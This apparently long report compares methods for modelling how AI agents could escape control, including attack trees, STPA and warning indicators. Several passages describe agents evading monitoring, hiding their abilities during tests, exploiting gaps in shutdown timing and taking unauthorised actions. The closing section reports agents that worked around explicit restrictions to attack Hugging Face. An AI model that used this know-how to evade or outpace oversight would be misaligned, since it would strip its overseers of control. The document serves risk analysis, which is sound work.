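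Outside checks are limited. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation, welcomes the added transparency but says Anthropic's reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It found several supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are less reassuring about an agent that waits for a better moment to act than about a careless one.

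The details of a test can matter as much as its result. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. An analyst who had used the test to set a value for O1, "automated monitoring misses it", would have needed to reconsider that value.

### Warning indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology starts from observed behaviour, adapting a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It distinguishes between indicators, which are behaviours that might signal loss of control, and indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. It proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

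The warning level rises as cases spread. At level 1, cases occur only in research, and level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different uses, and level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or three or more indicators in a single case. A first serious incident is hard to place on this scale because it would be isolated (level 2) but might cause measurable harm (level 4).

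In the tree for G, most indicators concern M or O, and only resource acquisition clearly concerns R ("it has computing to run on"). Drift has no obvious place in an attack tree, so the indicators may help detect a gradual loss of control that a tree would not include. The indicators do not show how close a particular agent is to achieving G or which safeguard would stop it.

### The methods compared

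| Method | Starts from | Attacker | Probabilities | Combinations | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | The attacker's goal | Whoever the analyst chooses | Optional | AND and OR | Change the affected leaves and recalculate |
| METR | A rogue deployment | A company's own agents | None | One AND node | Repeat the assessment |
| Threat matrix | Tactics | A capable misaligned agent | None, only capability ratings | None | Rate the techniques again after each major release |
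| MATRA | Harm to an asset | People and organisations, plus accidents | Low, moderate or high | AND and OR | Add new techniques to the affected branches |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Pathways to catastrophe | The company's own models | In words | Linked claims and a formula | Publish a new report |
| Warning indicators | Observed behaviour | Any AI system | None, only warning levels | Several indicators in one case | Add new incidents |

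These methods can supply much of the input for an attack tree. An analyst could take candidate leaves from the matrix, set some values using tests like METR's, and recalculate when a new indication appears. The resulting tree could support a safety case, a use that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends for quantitative models generally.

An advantage of METR's broad judgement over a tree is that an expert who believes a company's safeguards are poor can say so without identifying the route an agent would take. A tree counts only the routes that someone has drawn, so if the experts judge the risk to be much higher than the tree implies, the tree may be missing a branch.

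### What the law requires

Two important sets of rules call for risk assessment but don't prescribe any of these methods. Under Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories with the most advanced models should carry out systemic risk modelling. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what they are.

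California's law SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their risk assessments and plans for reducing the risk. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* summarises the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Such an outcome could be the root of an attack tree, but the law lets developers choose their method.

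Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for much more severe events, such as threats to human existence, than California's SB 53 does, and the company addresses the SB 53 definition in separate documents. A "very low" risk in its Risk Reports therefore does not refer to the events that SB 53 covers.

Krystal Jackson and colleagues propose a way to make legal thresholds measurable. They use a Bayesian network that includes safeguards as nodes to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold. A high enough probability could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. For now, if one developer submits an attack tree with a probability at the root and another submits a written argument that the risk is low, regulators have no agreed way to tell which company's agents are more dangerous.

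## Safety analysis that starts from the control system

An attack tree starts from what an attacker wants. The main alternative for studying loss of control, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the people and software that should keep a system safe, and looks for ways their control could fail even if every part works. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has been developing STPA since 2004. Carlucci and colleagues chose it and two related methods, STECA and FRAM, over attack trees to study coding agents inside an AI company.

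### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. No component had failed, but the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the ground.

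According to the handbook, older methods miss such accidents because they divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the results. This works only if the parts behave the same alone as together, do not influence each other through feedback loops, and fail at random. Software and people do not fit these assumptions. The handbook says that joining events with AND and OR does not help, because the result is still a set of event chains.

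STPA instead treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. The lander's software had a process model in which the spacecraft was already on the ground.

### The four steps of STPA

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The steps are:

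1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is any harm that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as the theft of confidential research. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Here, the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing it gives a safety constraint: the agent must not do so.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Mylius included the agent, its users, the monitoring software, a human auditor and the team that can shut the agent down.
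3. Find the unsafe control actions. For every command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could cause a hazard.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen, or why people or software might not carry out a safe one.

For the command "shut the agent down", the third step gives these results:

| Possible problem | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The team leaves the agent running while code is leaking |
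| Somebody gives it wrongly | The team shuts the agent down although nothing has leaked |
| The timing is wrong | The team waits too long after an attempted leak |
| The duration is wrong | The team keeps the agent shut down long after solving the problem |

In Mylius's scenario, the shutdown comes late because the company is under competitive pressure to finish its research, the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough. An attack tree could include these causes under "nobody finds and stops it", but the method does not prompt the analyst to look for them.

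Mylius found several causes that an earlier safety case sketch for the same agent had not made explicit. This is only weak evidence that STPA finds more than other methods, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled prompts for the fourth step. They sorted possible causes by where they occur in the loop of commands and feedback:

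| Part of the loop | Example |
|---|---|
| How the controller decides | People depend on the AI too much to switch it off |
| The controller's process model | The AI hid some of its abilities during tests, so its safeguards suit a weaker system |
| The AI system under control | The AI obeys only commands that do not interfere with its own goals |
| The channels for commands and feedback | The AI rejects a genuine command by claiming that the sender is an impostor |

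The study covers only human controllers and an AI system already in operation. It leaves out interactions between agents, so it would not cover the earlier example of two agents that pooled their access to reach a cluster.

Sourbut's essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by Leveson, extends the same loop upwards to company leaders, regulators and the public. At each level, people need to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. If a copy of an agent ran outside its developer's systems, for example, the developer would not sense what it was doing. Lobbying could distort a regulator's decisions, and automating research could leave fewer employees to notice and report a problem.

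Unlike most things that people control, an AI agent could interfere at any of these levels. In Sourbut's description, loss of control therefore often begins with a breach and then escalates, and each loss of oversight can make the next one easier. This turns a safety problem into a security problem with an opponent, which attack trees were designed to analyse.

### Coding agents inside an AI company

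Carlucci and colleagues began with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), in which an analyst looks for gaps in a written plan of control. AI companies do not publish such plans, so the team assembled one for a generic company from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They found about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent. Four duties had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use
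- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Companies may have assigned these duties privately, so the finding covers only what outsiders can check. The team also reported that the plan names someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. The team's list of controls partly contradicts this, because it gives the safety executive the power to restrict deployment as well. The clearer gap is that nobody is named to pause a model already in use.

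For STPA, they modelled three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the agent. One unsafe control action they highlight is the safety team stopping an agent only after it has done harm. The alert may have waited in a queue, or the company may have taken too long to approve the shutdown. In the public documents they used, a person reviews an alert about 30 minutes after the agent finishes a session, while some agents work for hours or days. A correct decision to stop an agent can therefore come too late to prevent harm. Stopping the agent may also leave other processes it started still running.

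The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with ordinary variation in work. The analyst lists the main activities, describes how each normally varies, and traces how variations in one affect the others. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities and found four ways in which safeguards could erode without anything breaking:

- The rules for agents, monitoring and review all loosen together, because staff are under the same pressure to work faster.
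- The company switches to a new model overnight, but its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- Agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation, so people judge new work against standards that agents wrote.
- Reviewers read an agent's explanation alongside its code and tend to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

None of the four patterns requires a misaligned agent. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. FRAM also relies on watching people work, but the team had only public documents. The patterns are plausible, but the study does not show that they are happening at any company.

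### How much of the objection applies to attack trees

These findings strengthen the case against attack trees. Each safeguard at a company might pass its own test while the safeguards as a whole gradually stop working. An analyst would then have no broken part to put in a leaf and no single event to put at the root. Some of the causes would feed back into each other, as when agents write the tests for later agents, and a tree cannot show these loops. An analyst using a tree could therefore keep calculating the same low probability while the real risk rose.

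The point about broken parts applies mainly to fault trees. A step in an attack tree can succeed because something works as intended, as the shared folder did in the example of the two agents. But a leaf such as "automated monitoring misses it" makes it easy to think only about failures and forget that monitoring might catch the agent too late.

An attack tree needs a definite root but, unlike an event tree, no triggering event. The root can be a state that develops slowly. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, describe controls that weaken over time until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. An analyst can draw a tree for that event, with the weakened controls as leaves. Leveson warns, however, that accident investigators often address only the triggering event and overlook how the organisation let its controls weaken. A tree that shows one route in detail could encourage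 the same mistake.

STPA also requires definite losses and hazards, but not an opponent. One hazard in Carlucci and colleagues' study is that safeguards do not match the abilities of the model in use. A company could reach that state through many small decisions, none meant to cause harm. An attack tree can include the resulting weakness as a leaf, but not the feedback loop that produced it.

### Limits of STPA

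The handbook reports that in every comparison made, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) is less favourable to STPA. It compares STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the ways each part could fail, on a system that helps cars avoid collisions. Both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found 9, and FMEA alone found 8. A different person applied each method, so some of the difference may come from the analysts.

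Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, included fault trees. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on systems for train doors, car brakes and avoiding aircraft collisions:

| Method | Average share of all software safety requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
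| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

The shares add up to 100%, so they seem to compare the lengths of the lists rather than how much of a common list each method covered. STPA took the longest but still produced the most requirements per minute. The students were looking for software requirements, which suits STPA. Neither study tested attack trees.

STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, but an analyst can trace scenarios to the losses they might cause and prioritise those that threaten the worst losses. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because, without operating data, any estimates would have looked more reliable than they were. Without a ranking, a developer can be left with a very long list of scenarios. The team used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another instance of it to group them into 35 types.

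They acknowledge that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools themselves and found hazards such as unrecorded calls to the model and rules that change between runs. A model asked how agents might escape control could also share the blind spots of the agents under study.

Analysts using STPA can also list different losses. Mylius listed six for agents working inside an AI company, and so did Carlucci and colleagues, but only Carlucci and colleagues included the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. Mylius was demonstrating the method on leaks and noted that a full study might add losses. Still, the difference shows that an analyst can leave out something important in the first step of STPA, just as they can when building an attack tree. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building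 Scenarios*, proposed a more formal version of the last step, partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### One scenario, several methods

Suppose an agent can make an unauthorised change to a company's live systems in two ways. It can submit code for a reviewer to approve, or request a command for an employee to approve. Each of them wrongly approves one time in ten, and monitoring misses one unauthorised change in five. In the analyst's first attack tree, each route succeeds only if the change is wrongly approved AND monitoring misses it, so its probability is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The rates are invented, and the calculation holds only if the agent tries and the checks are independent.

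An analyst using STPA would check whether the order to stop the agent could come too late. Approved code goes live after 20 minutes and commands take effect at once, but nobody reads an alert for 30 minutes. Monitoring therefore cannot prevent either kind of change, even when it works perfectly, and the probability of each route is really 0.10. One remedy is to hold approved code until someone has dealt with any alerts. The tree shows how much this would help:

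| Situation | Agent tries both routes | Agent picks the better route |
|---|---|---|
| Tree as first drawn | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Tree corrected for the delay | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Code waits for monitoring | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Code and commands both wait | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Making only the code wait does not stop an agent that can choose another route. A thorough STPA would list both delays, but STPA has no rule for calculating that fixing one does little unless the other is fixed too.

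An analyst using FRAM would expect these figures to change. After a year of growing workloads, reviewers and employees might wrongly approve one request in five. Staff might also have turned off alerts that seemed unhelpful, so monitoring misses three changes in ten. Even if code and commands both wait, the probability of each route would then rise from 0.02 to 0.06. The tree can show this increase only if somebody measures the new values. An analyst using STECA would look in the company's plan for who must measure them and who has the authority to make commands wait.

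## How well attack graphs and fault trees have predicted real events

With the invented leaf values, G would happen once in about 270 model-years, so a developer could not check this estimate by waiting. But the methods behind it are much older than AI agents, and computer security and engineering offer some evidence of their predictive validity, meaning how well their outputs match what later happens.

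A fair test needs a prediction made without knowledge of the outcome, an observed outcome, and a second method for comparison. If analysts know the outcome, they can adjust a model until it fits. The comparison is needed because a useless method can look accurate. If attackers break into 20 of 100 machines, a forecaster who says every machine is safe is right about 80 of them.

### Two days of attacks on 199 machines

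In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested MulVAL, the program that generates attack graphs from facts and rules. They knew of no earlier study that compared such a tool's output with observed attacks.

The test network contained eight fictitious organisations with 199 target machines. Scripts imitated employees who opened every attachment and clicked every link. A commercial scanner searched the machines for known software flaws, and configuration files supplied most of the other facts. MulVAL used this data to compute which machines an attacker on the internet could fully control. Its graphs contained 495,360 routes of up to 60 steps.

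Two teams of security specialists then attacked the network for 48 hours in November 2012, looking for hidden keys. They used only publicly available tools and took full control of 40 machines:

| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers took control | Attackers did not | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

Machines that MulVAL classified as impossible to control were over three times as likely to be compromised as those it classified as possible to control. Its predictions were right for 91 of the 199 machines, or 46%. Predicting that no machine would be compromised would have been right for 159, or 80%. Only 6 of the 80 machines that MulVAL classified as possible to control were compromised, while a random choice of 80 would have included about 16 of the 40 compromised machines.

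Attackers took 24 of the 40 machines through the same old Windows flaw, which the scanner had missed, so one missing fact caused many of the errors. Many machines were also near-copies, because the researchers built all 199 from 88 templates. The test therefore contains fewer independent cases than the table suggests, and its results don't justify doing the opposite of what MulVAL recommends.

### Bad input and bad rules

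The attackers entered all 34 "impossible" machines through flaws that the scanner had not reported. These omissions were only part of the problem. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL predicted full control of only 7 of the machines and limited access to the other 27.

The reason was one of MulVAL's rules, which assumed that exploiting a flaw over the network gives an attacker only an ordinary user's access, whereas the flaws in this test gave full control at once. After the researchers corrected this rule too, the graph included all 40 machines according to their results section, or all but one according to their conclusion.

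MulVAL's method of combining facts was not at fault. But the people who made these corrections already knew which flaws the attackers had used, which a defender would not know beforehand. The paper cites earlier research in which scanners found only about half of the flaws in a network. Sommestad and Sandström also reject the objection that their study tested the scanner rather than attack graphs, because researchers promote attack graphs as a method that can run automatically on scanner output.

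Correcting the input still leaves false alarms. When the missing flaws were added and any level of access counted as a success, MulVAL predicted all 40 losses but also listed the vast majority of the machines that survived. Such a graph does little to help a defender decide which machines to protect first.

The 74 apparent false alarms in the original test are harder to judge, because the attackers had only two days and sometimes scanned a machine and found nothing worth trying. They might have compromised some of these machines in a longer test. A prediction that an attack is impossible is stronger, because a single successful attack refutes it.

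A graph like MulVAL's is conservative only if it includes every relevant fact and rule, and in this case some of both were missing. A graph that shows no route from a developer's agents to outside computing is therefore weak evidence that no route exists. Routes that a graph does show are still worth investigating.

### A test with newer rules

In *Hierarchical Modeling of Cyber Assets in Kill Chain Attack Graphs* (2024), Sadlek, Husák and Čeleda tested an attack graph generator with rules for almost 60 ATT&CK techniques. They used network traffic and system logs from an exercise in which six teams defended identical networks. They identified 13 goals from the attacks in the exercise and checked whether the graphs contained a route to each.

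The graphs reached 22 of 78 goals: five for one team, four for each of four teams, and one for the remaining team. Sadlek and colleagues attribute the misses to techniques their rules did not cover and to a limited list of flaws. For the team with one goal, the logs probably contained too little information about its network.

This is weaker evidence than the Swedish test. The data came from the exercise itself, so the graphs were not forecasts. The paper also does not report how often the graphs led to goals that nobody attacked. One team's graph contained 164,400 routes, so it could include a real attack without helping anyone predict it.

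### Experts' estimates against real attacks

The graphs in these tests only classified attacks as possible or impossible. An analyst who wants probabilities often has to ask experts. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) checked the accuracy of such estimates in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*. Before a cyber defence exercise, 15 participants estimated the chance that an attacker could take over a machine remotely in eight scenarios. The exercise then provided data on one of them.

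A formula fitted to the experts' answers predicted that 80.5% of attacks would succeed, but only 56 of 169 (33.1%) did. Individual estimates for that scenario ranged from 50% to 99%, so every expert overestimated the success rate. The most accurate expert had 13 years of experience but rated their own expertise at only 3 out of 5, and several less accurate colleagues appeared better qualified.

An error of this size grows quickly in an attack tree. An AND node with three independent steps that each succeed 80.5% of the time has a probability of 0.52. At the observed rate, the probability is 0.036, about 14 times lower.

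The comparison has some weaknesses. Success rates for the seven systems varied from 5.6% to 77.8%, so the average describes none of them well. The scenario also assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user of the service under attack, which was not always true in the exercise. This mismatch explains only part of the gap, because the experts' average for the same scenario without such access was 52.3%.

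The meaning of "attack" matters more. Holm and colleagues counted attempts by grouping alarms from monitoring software, but some experts may have taken "attack" to mean a whole series of attempts against one machine. By that definition, the success rate was 100%, because the attackers took over every system at least once, and the experts' answers were too low rather than too high. An analyst who asks for the value of "it sets itself up there" should therefore specify how many attempts the agent gets and how long it has.

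Several of the same researchers built CySeMoL, the Cyber Security Modeling Language, a tool that calculates the probability that attacks on a company's systems will succeed. When Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm tested it in 2013, its assessments were about as reasonable and correct as those of a security professional, so it might replace an expensive expert. But they judged the assessments against expert opinion rather than real attacks, and experts can be badly wrong about whether real attacks will succeed.

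In *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk*, Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues argue that methods based on attack graphs often rely on such judgements instead of data. They propose experiments in which teams with known skill levels attack controlled copies of a network. Researchers would see failed attacks as well as successful ones, and could change one safeguard at a time. One drawback is that competing teams keep attacking the same target, whereas a criminal might give up and look for an easier one.

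### Forecasts that get a score

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published software flaw a probability of being exploited in the next 30 days. Its developers can check these forecasts and improve the model because they have evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws a month.

*Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company that maintains EPSS, compares the system with CVSS, a common score for how severe a flaw is. A company that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix 50.7% of all flaws. It would fix 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the next 30 days, but only about 6% of the flaws it fixed would be exploited ones. With EPSS, the company could fix roughly the same share of exploited flaws by fixing 6% of all flaws, and 47% of the flaws it fixed would be exploited ones.

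EPSS forecasts need updating to stay accurate, as version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives version 5, released in June 2026, a score of 0.633 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data.

An independent test was less flattering. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores of new flaws as they stood 30 days after publication. They selected the top 5% by each method and counted how many the US government added to its list of known exploited flaws in the following 180 days:

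| Flaws published | Later added to the list | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | CVSS with ties broken differently | Expected from a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 | 0.6 |

For 2025, EPSS clearly did better than both alternatives but still missed 24 of the 40 flaws. The 2026 sample is too small to show whether EPSS or CVSS did better, because the result depends on how one breaks ties between flaws with the same CVSS score. The test also left out 92 flaws from the 2025 period that were already on the list by day 30. A defender who waited that long to decide would have been too late for most of the listed flaws.

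*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that 275 exploited flaws, 22.4% of those it examined, had no Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score before their exploitation became known. It also criticises EPSS for giving low scores to flaws that attackers did exploit. Those low scores alone do not prove the forecasts wrong, because if 1,000 flaws each have a 1% probability of exploitation, attackers should exploit about ten of them. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) points out that lists of exploited flaws may be incomplete, so the outcomes are also uncertain.

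EPSS forecasts whether anyone will exploit a flaw anywhere, not whether an attack on a particular company will succeed, so an analyst cannot simply copy an EPSS value into a leaf. It also does not test whether a model combines steps correctly. Attack graphs lack the steady supply of outcomes that lets people find and correct errors in EPSS.

### Fault trees and nuclear reactors

Engineers have long used fault trees to estimate the chance of rare disasters. The best-known example is the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed with Saul Levine of the US Atomic Energy Commission. It combined fault trees with event trees and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

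Operating experience alone could not support such a low number. CCNR's *Introductory Note*, a campaign group's copy of the study's summary, mentions about 200 reactor-years without any fuel melting. By the rule of 3/*n*, that record suggests only that the risk was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's model produced an estimate 300 times lower than that limit.

According to a history by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, fault trees were good at revealing unexpected weaknesses. The odds of a meltdown calculated from them were realistic only if engineers had enough data and enough imagination to think of the important sequences of failures. Some officials nevertheless wanted to use a fault-tree study to prove that reactors were safe.

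According to the NRC, a 1978 review praised the study's methods but called some of its calculations "indefensible" and criticised its summary for ignoring the uncertainty. The commission then withdrew its endorsement of the summary and accepted the reviewers' doubts about the study's absolute risk estimates.

In March 1979, two months after the regulator distanced itself from the study's numbers, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small losses of coolant and operator mistakes as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred in the accident. The accident therefore supported the study's account of how a meltdown might happen.

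Later experience is only a weak test of the study's estimate that a reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. US commercial power plants of the type studied have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. The estimate implies 0.2 meltdowns in 4,000 reactor-years and an 18% chance of at least one, so a single meltdown is not enough to refute it.

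The worldwide record looks worse. By the end of 2011, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores in roughly 14,500 reactor-years. The expected number at the study's rate is about 0.7. But the study analysed American plants, and the reactor at Chernobyl had a very different design. Three of the five cores were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the power supplies of several reactors, so counting them as three independent failures would repeat the mistake of overlooking a common cause.

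The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* criticises reactor risk assessments for assuming that plants always follow safety requirements, despite more than a thousand reported violations a year. An attack tree for AI agents would contain the same error if the analyst based the values for monitoring and review on a company's written policy instead of its actual practice.

### Two Space Shuttles in 135 flights

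After the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one for about every 68 flights.

If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' figure, it is 39%. The record therefore rules out the managers' estimate but does not confirm the engineers', because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk per flight between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19.

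The Challenger accident is a better test of people's confidence than of fault trees, because NASA had relied mainly on lists of critical parts and had not used a full probabilistic model to estimate the risk of a flight. Its analysts later calculated that the risk had been about 1 in 10 for the early flights, far above even the engineers' estimate. They had hindsight, so their result is not a successful prediction either. It does show that an average over the whole programme can hide a large change in risk, which is also likely for AI agents whose models and safeguards change every few months.

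### Whether trees help people find threats

A tree can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong, as the Reactor Safety Study showed by drawing attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. Several experiments have tested whether drawing a tree has a more modest benefit, helping people think of more threats.

In 2009, Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases, which add hostile actions to a diagram of a system's normal uses. In two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants, each person used both methods on different tasks. Participants found more threats with attack trees, especially when they had no ready-made diagram of normal uses to start from. They liked the two methods about equally, and how much a person liked a method did not predict how well they did with it.

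The participants were students, but Péter Karpati and colleagues published a later experiment in 2014 with professionals at their workplace, and its results also favoured attack trees. Misuse cases tended to reveal threats that belonged to earlier stages of development, so the researchers recommended using both methods.

*An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* tested bow-tie diagrams, which link an event's causes to its consequences. Graduate students with no experience of security modelling did about as well as security experts. That result held for a well-defined problem and a familiar system, but an analyst studying how AI agents might escape control may have neither.

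Such experiments count the threats people list, but a long list can consist mostly of unimportant ones. Opdahl and Sindre compared two kinds of diagram, so their result does not show how much better either is than an ordinary discussion. They also did not check the threats against later attacks.

A tree may also help mainly the person who draws it, since readers of a finished tree can overlook large gaps, as they did in the 1978 experiment with a fault tree for a car that would not start.

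## Testing loss-of-control models against experiments and the incidents of 2026

Engineers can check a reactor's fault tree against decades of operating records, but no comparable record exists for loss of control of AI agents. Researchers can run simulations, which produce plenty of outcomes, though these may not resemble real ones. They can also study the few real incidents, whose outcomes they already know.

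### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

Yao Huang of Tsinghua University and colleagues tried the first approach in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They used 29 tests to score each AI model on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. An AND node multiplies independent probabilities in the same way.

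To test whether the product predicts anything, they wrote 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each. In one scenario, an agent short of memory can shut down another agent's program to make room for its own. A case counted as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and a second AI model failed to detect it when reading the record afterwards.

Across 13 models, the score had a linear correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate. Differences in score therefore account for about 71% of the variation in failure rate between models (0.84 squared). With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models also belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen.

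The second figure, 0.57, comes from 260 pairs, each of one model and one scenario. Huang and colleagues scored each pair on only the aspects of motive, capability and evasion that the scenario involved. That score accounts for about 32% of the variation in failure rates. Part of the drop is noise, because each failure rate now depends on 20 cases instead of 400. A model that truly fails 30% of the time could easily fail in 20% or 40% of such a small sample. Averaging over all the scenarios also hides what is particular to each one.

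The score predicts fairly well which models fail most often, but much less well where a particular model will fail. A developer deciding which branch of an attack tree to block needs to know where the model will fail.

The score is not a probability either, since all the models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, yet Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases. A high correlation also does not show that multiplying is the right rule, because adding the three scores might work about as well. An experiment with safeguards comes close to testing this but cannot tell the two rules apart. Training Qwen3.5-27B against its worst motives cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitoring model which forms of evasion to expect cut it to 30% alone, and doing both cut it to 22%. The combined rate should be about 23% if the two effects multiply, as 0.32 × (0.25 ÷ 0.32) × (0.30 ÷ 0.32), and also if they add,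 as 0.32 − 0.07 − 0.02.

Failure in these simulations is weak evidence about real loss of control, mainly because the instructions often supplied the motive. One prompt told the agent to keep a forbidden copy of a malicious program, and another gave it a persona that regarded safety training as a burden. An agent that misbehaved may only have been following its instructions. The same team built each scenario from the aspects it scored, which makes a correlation more likely. Nobody in the simulations tried to regain control, although the difficulty of regaining it is central to most definitions of loss of control. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs more realistic simulations.

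### An AND node under test

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested a smaller combination of conditions. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to save space. The summary may keep the goal but lose the limits, such as an instruction to wait for approval before changing a live system. The researchers varied whether the agent still had its limits and whether a forbidden action was available in the simulated environment. The task was always legitimate, and the agent could always finish it without breaking a rule.

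Each row of this table covers 300 runs with five models:

| Agent still has its limits | Forbidden action available | Runs with an unauthorised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros were inevitable, because an agent cannot take an action that does not exist, so they are not evidence that this is an AND node. Losing the limits made a violation much more likely, raising the rate from 9.3% to 55%, but it was not necessary, since agents crossed limits they could still read in 28 runs. A more accurate tree has an AND node with the forbidden action on one branch and an OR node on the other, because the agent may either lose its limits or ignore them.

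In a second study with ten other kinds of task, agents broke their limits in 62% of 250 runs when those limits were missing. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models. When Ying and colleagues restored the limits and changed nothing else, the rate fell to zero, though by the rule of 3/*n* the true rate for those tasks could still be as high as about 1%. Agents also broke no limits in 100 further runs with summaries that kept them, so a developer could block this branch with little effort by making sure that summaries never drop the limits. Ying and colleagues compare that result with a rate of 87% for summaries that left the limits out, but that figure comes from the four tasks with the highest rates in the second study, so it exaggerates the usual difference.

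Ying and colleagues count any unauthorised effect as loss of control, even a refund the agent had no authority to pay. Most such cases would count only as deviations on the spectrum that Stix and colleagues proposed. The study is more useful as evidence about motive, because none of its agents had any goal except finishing the task. An attack tree that requires the agent to have a goal of escaping would therefore have missed every violation.

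### The attack on Hugging Face

METR and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR found that the agents' instructions clearly restricted how they could solve their tasks, and that the agents discussed this restriction at length while working around it. OpenAI published its own technical report.

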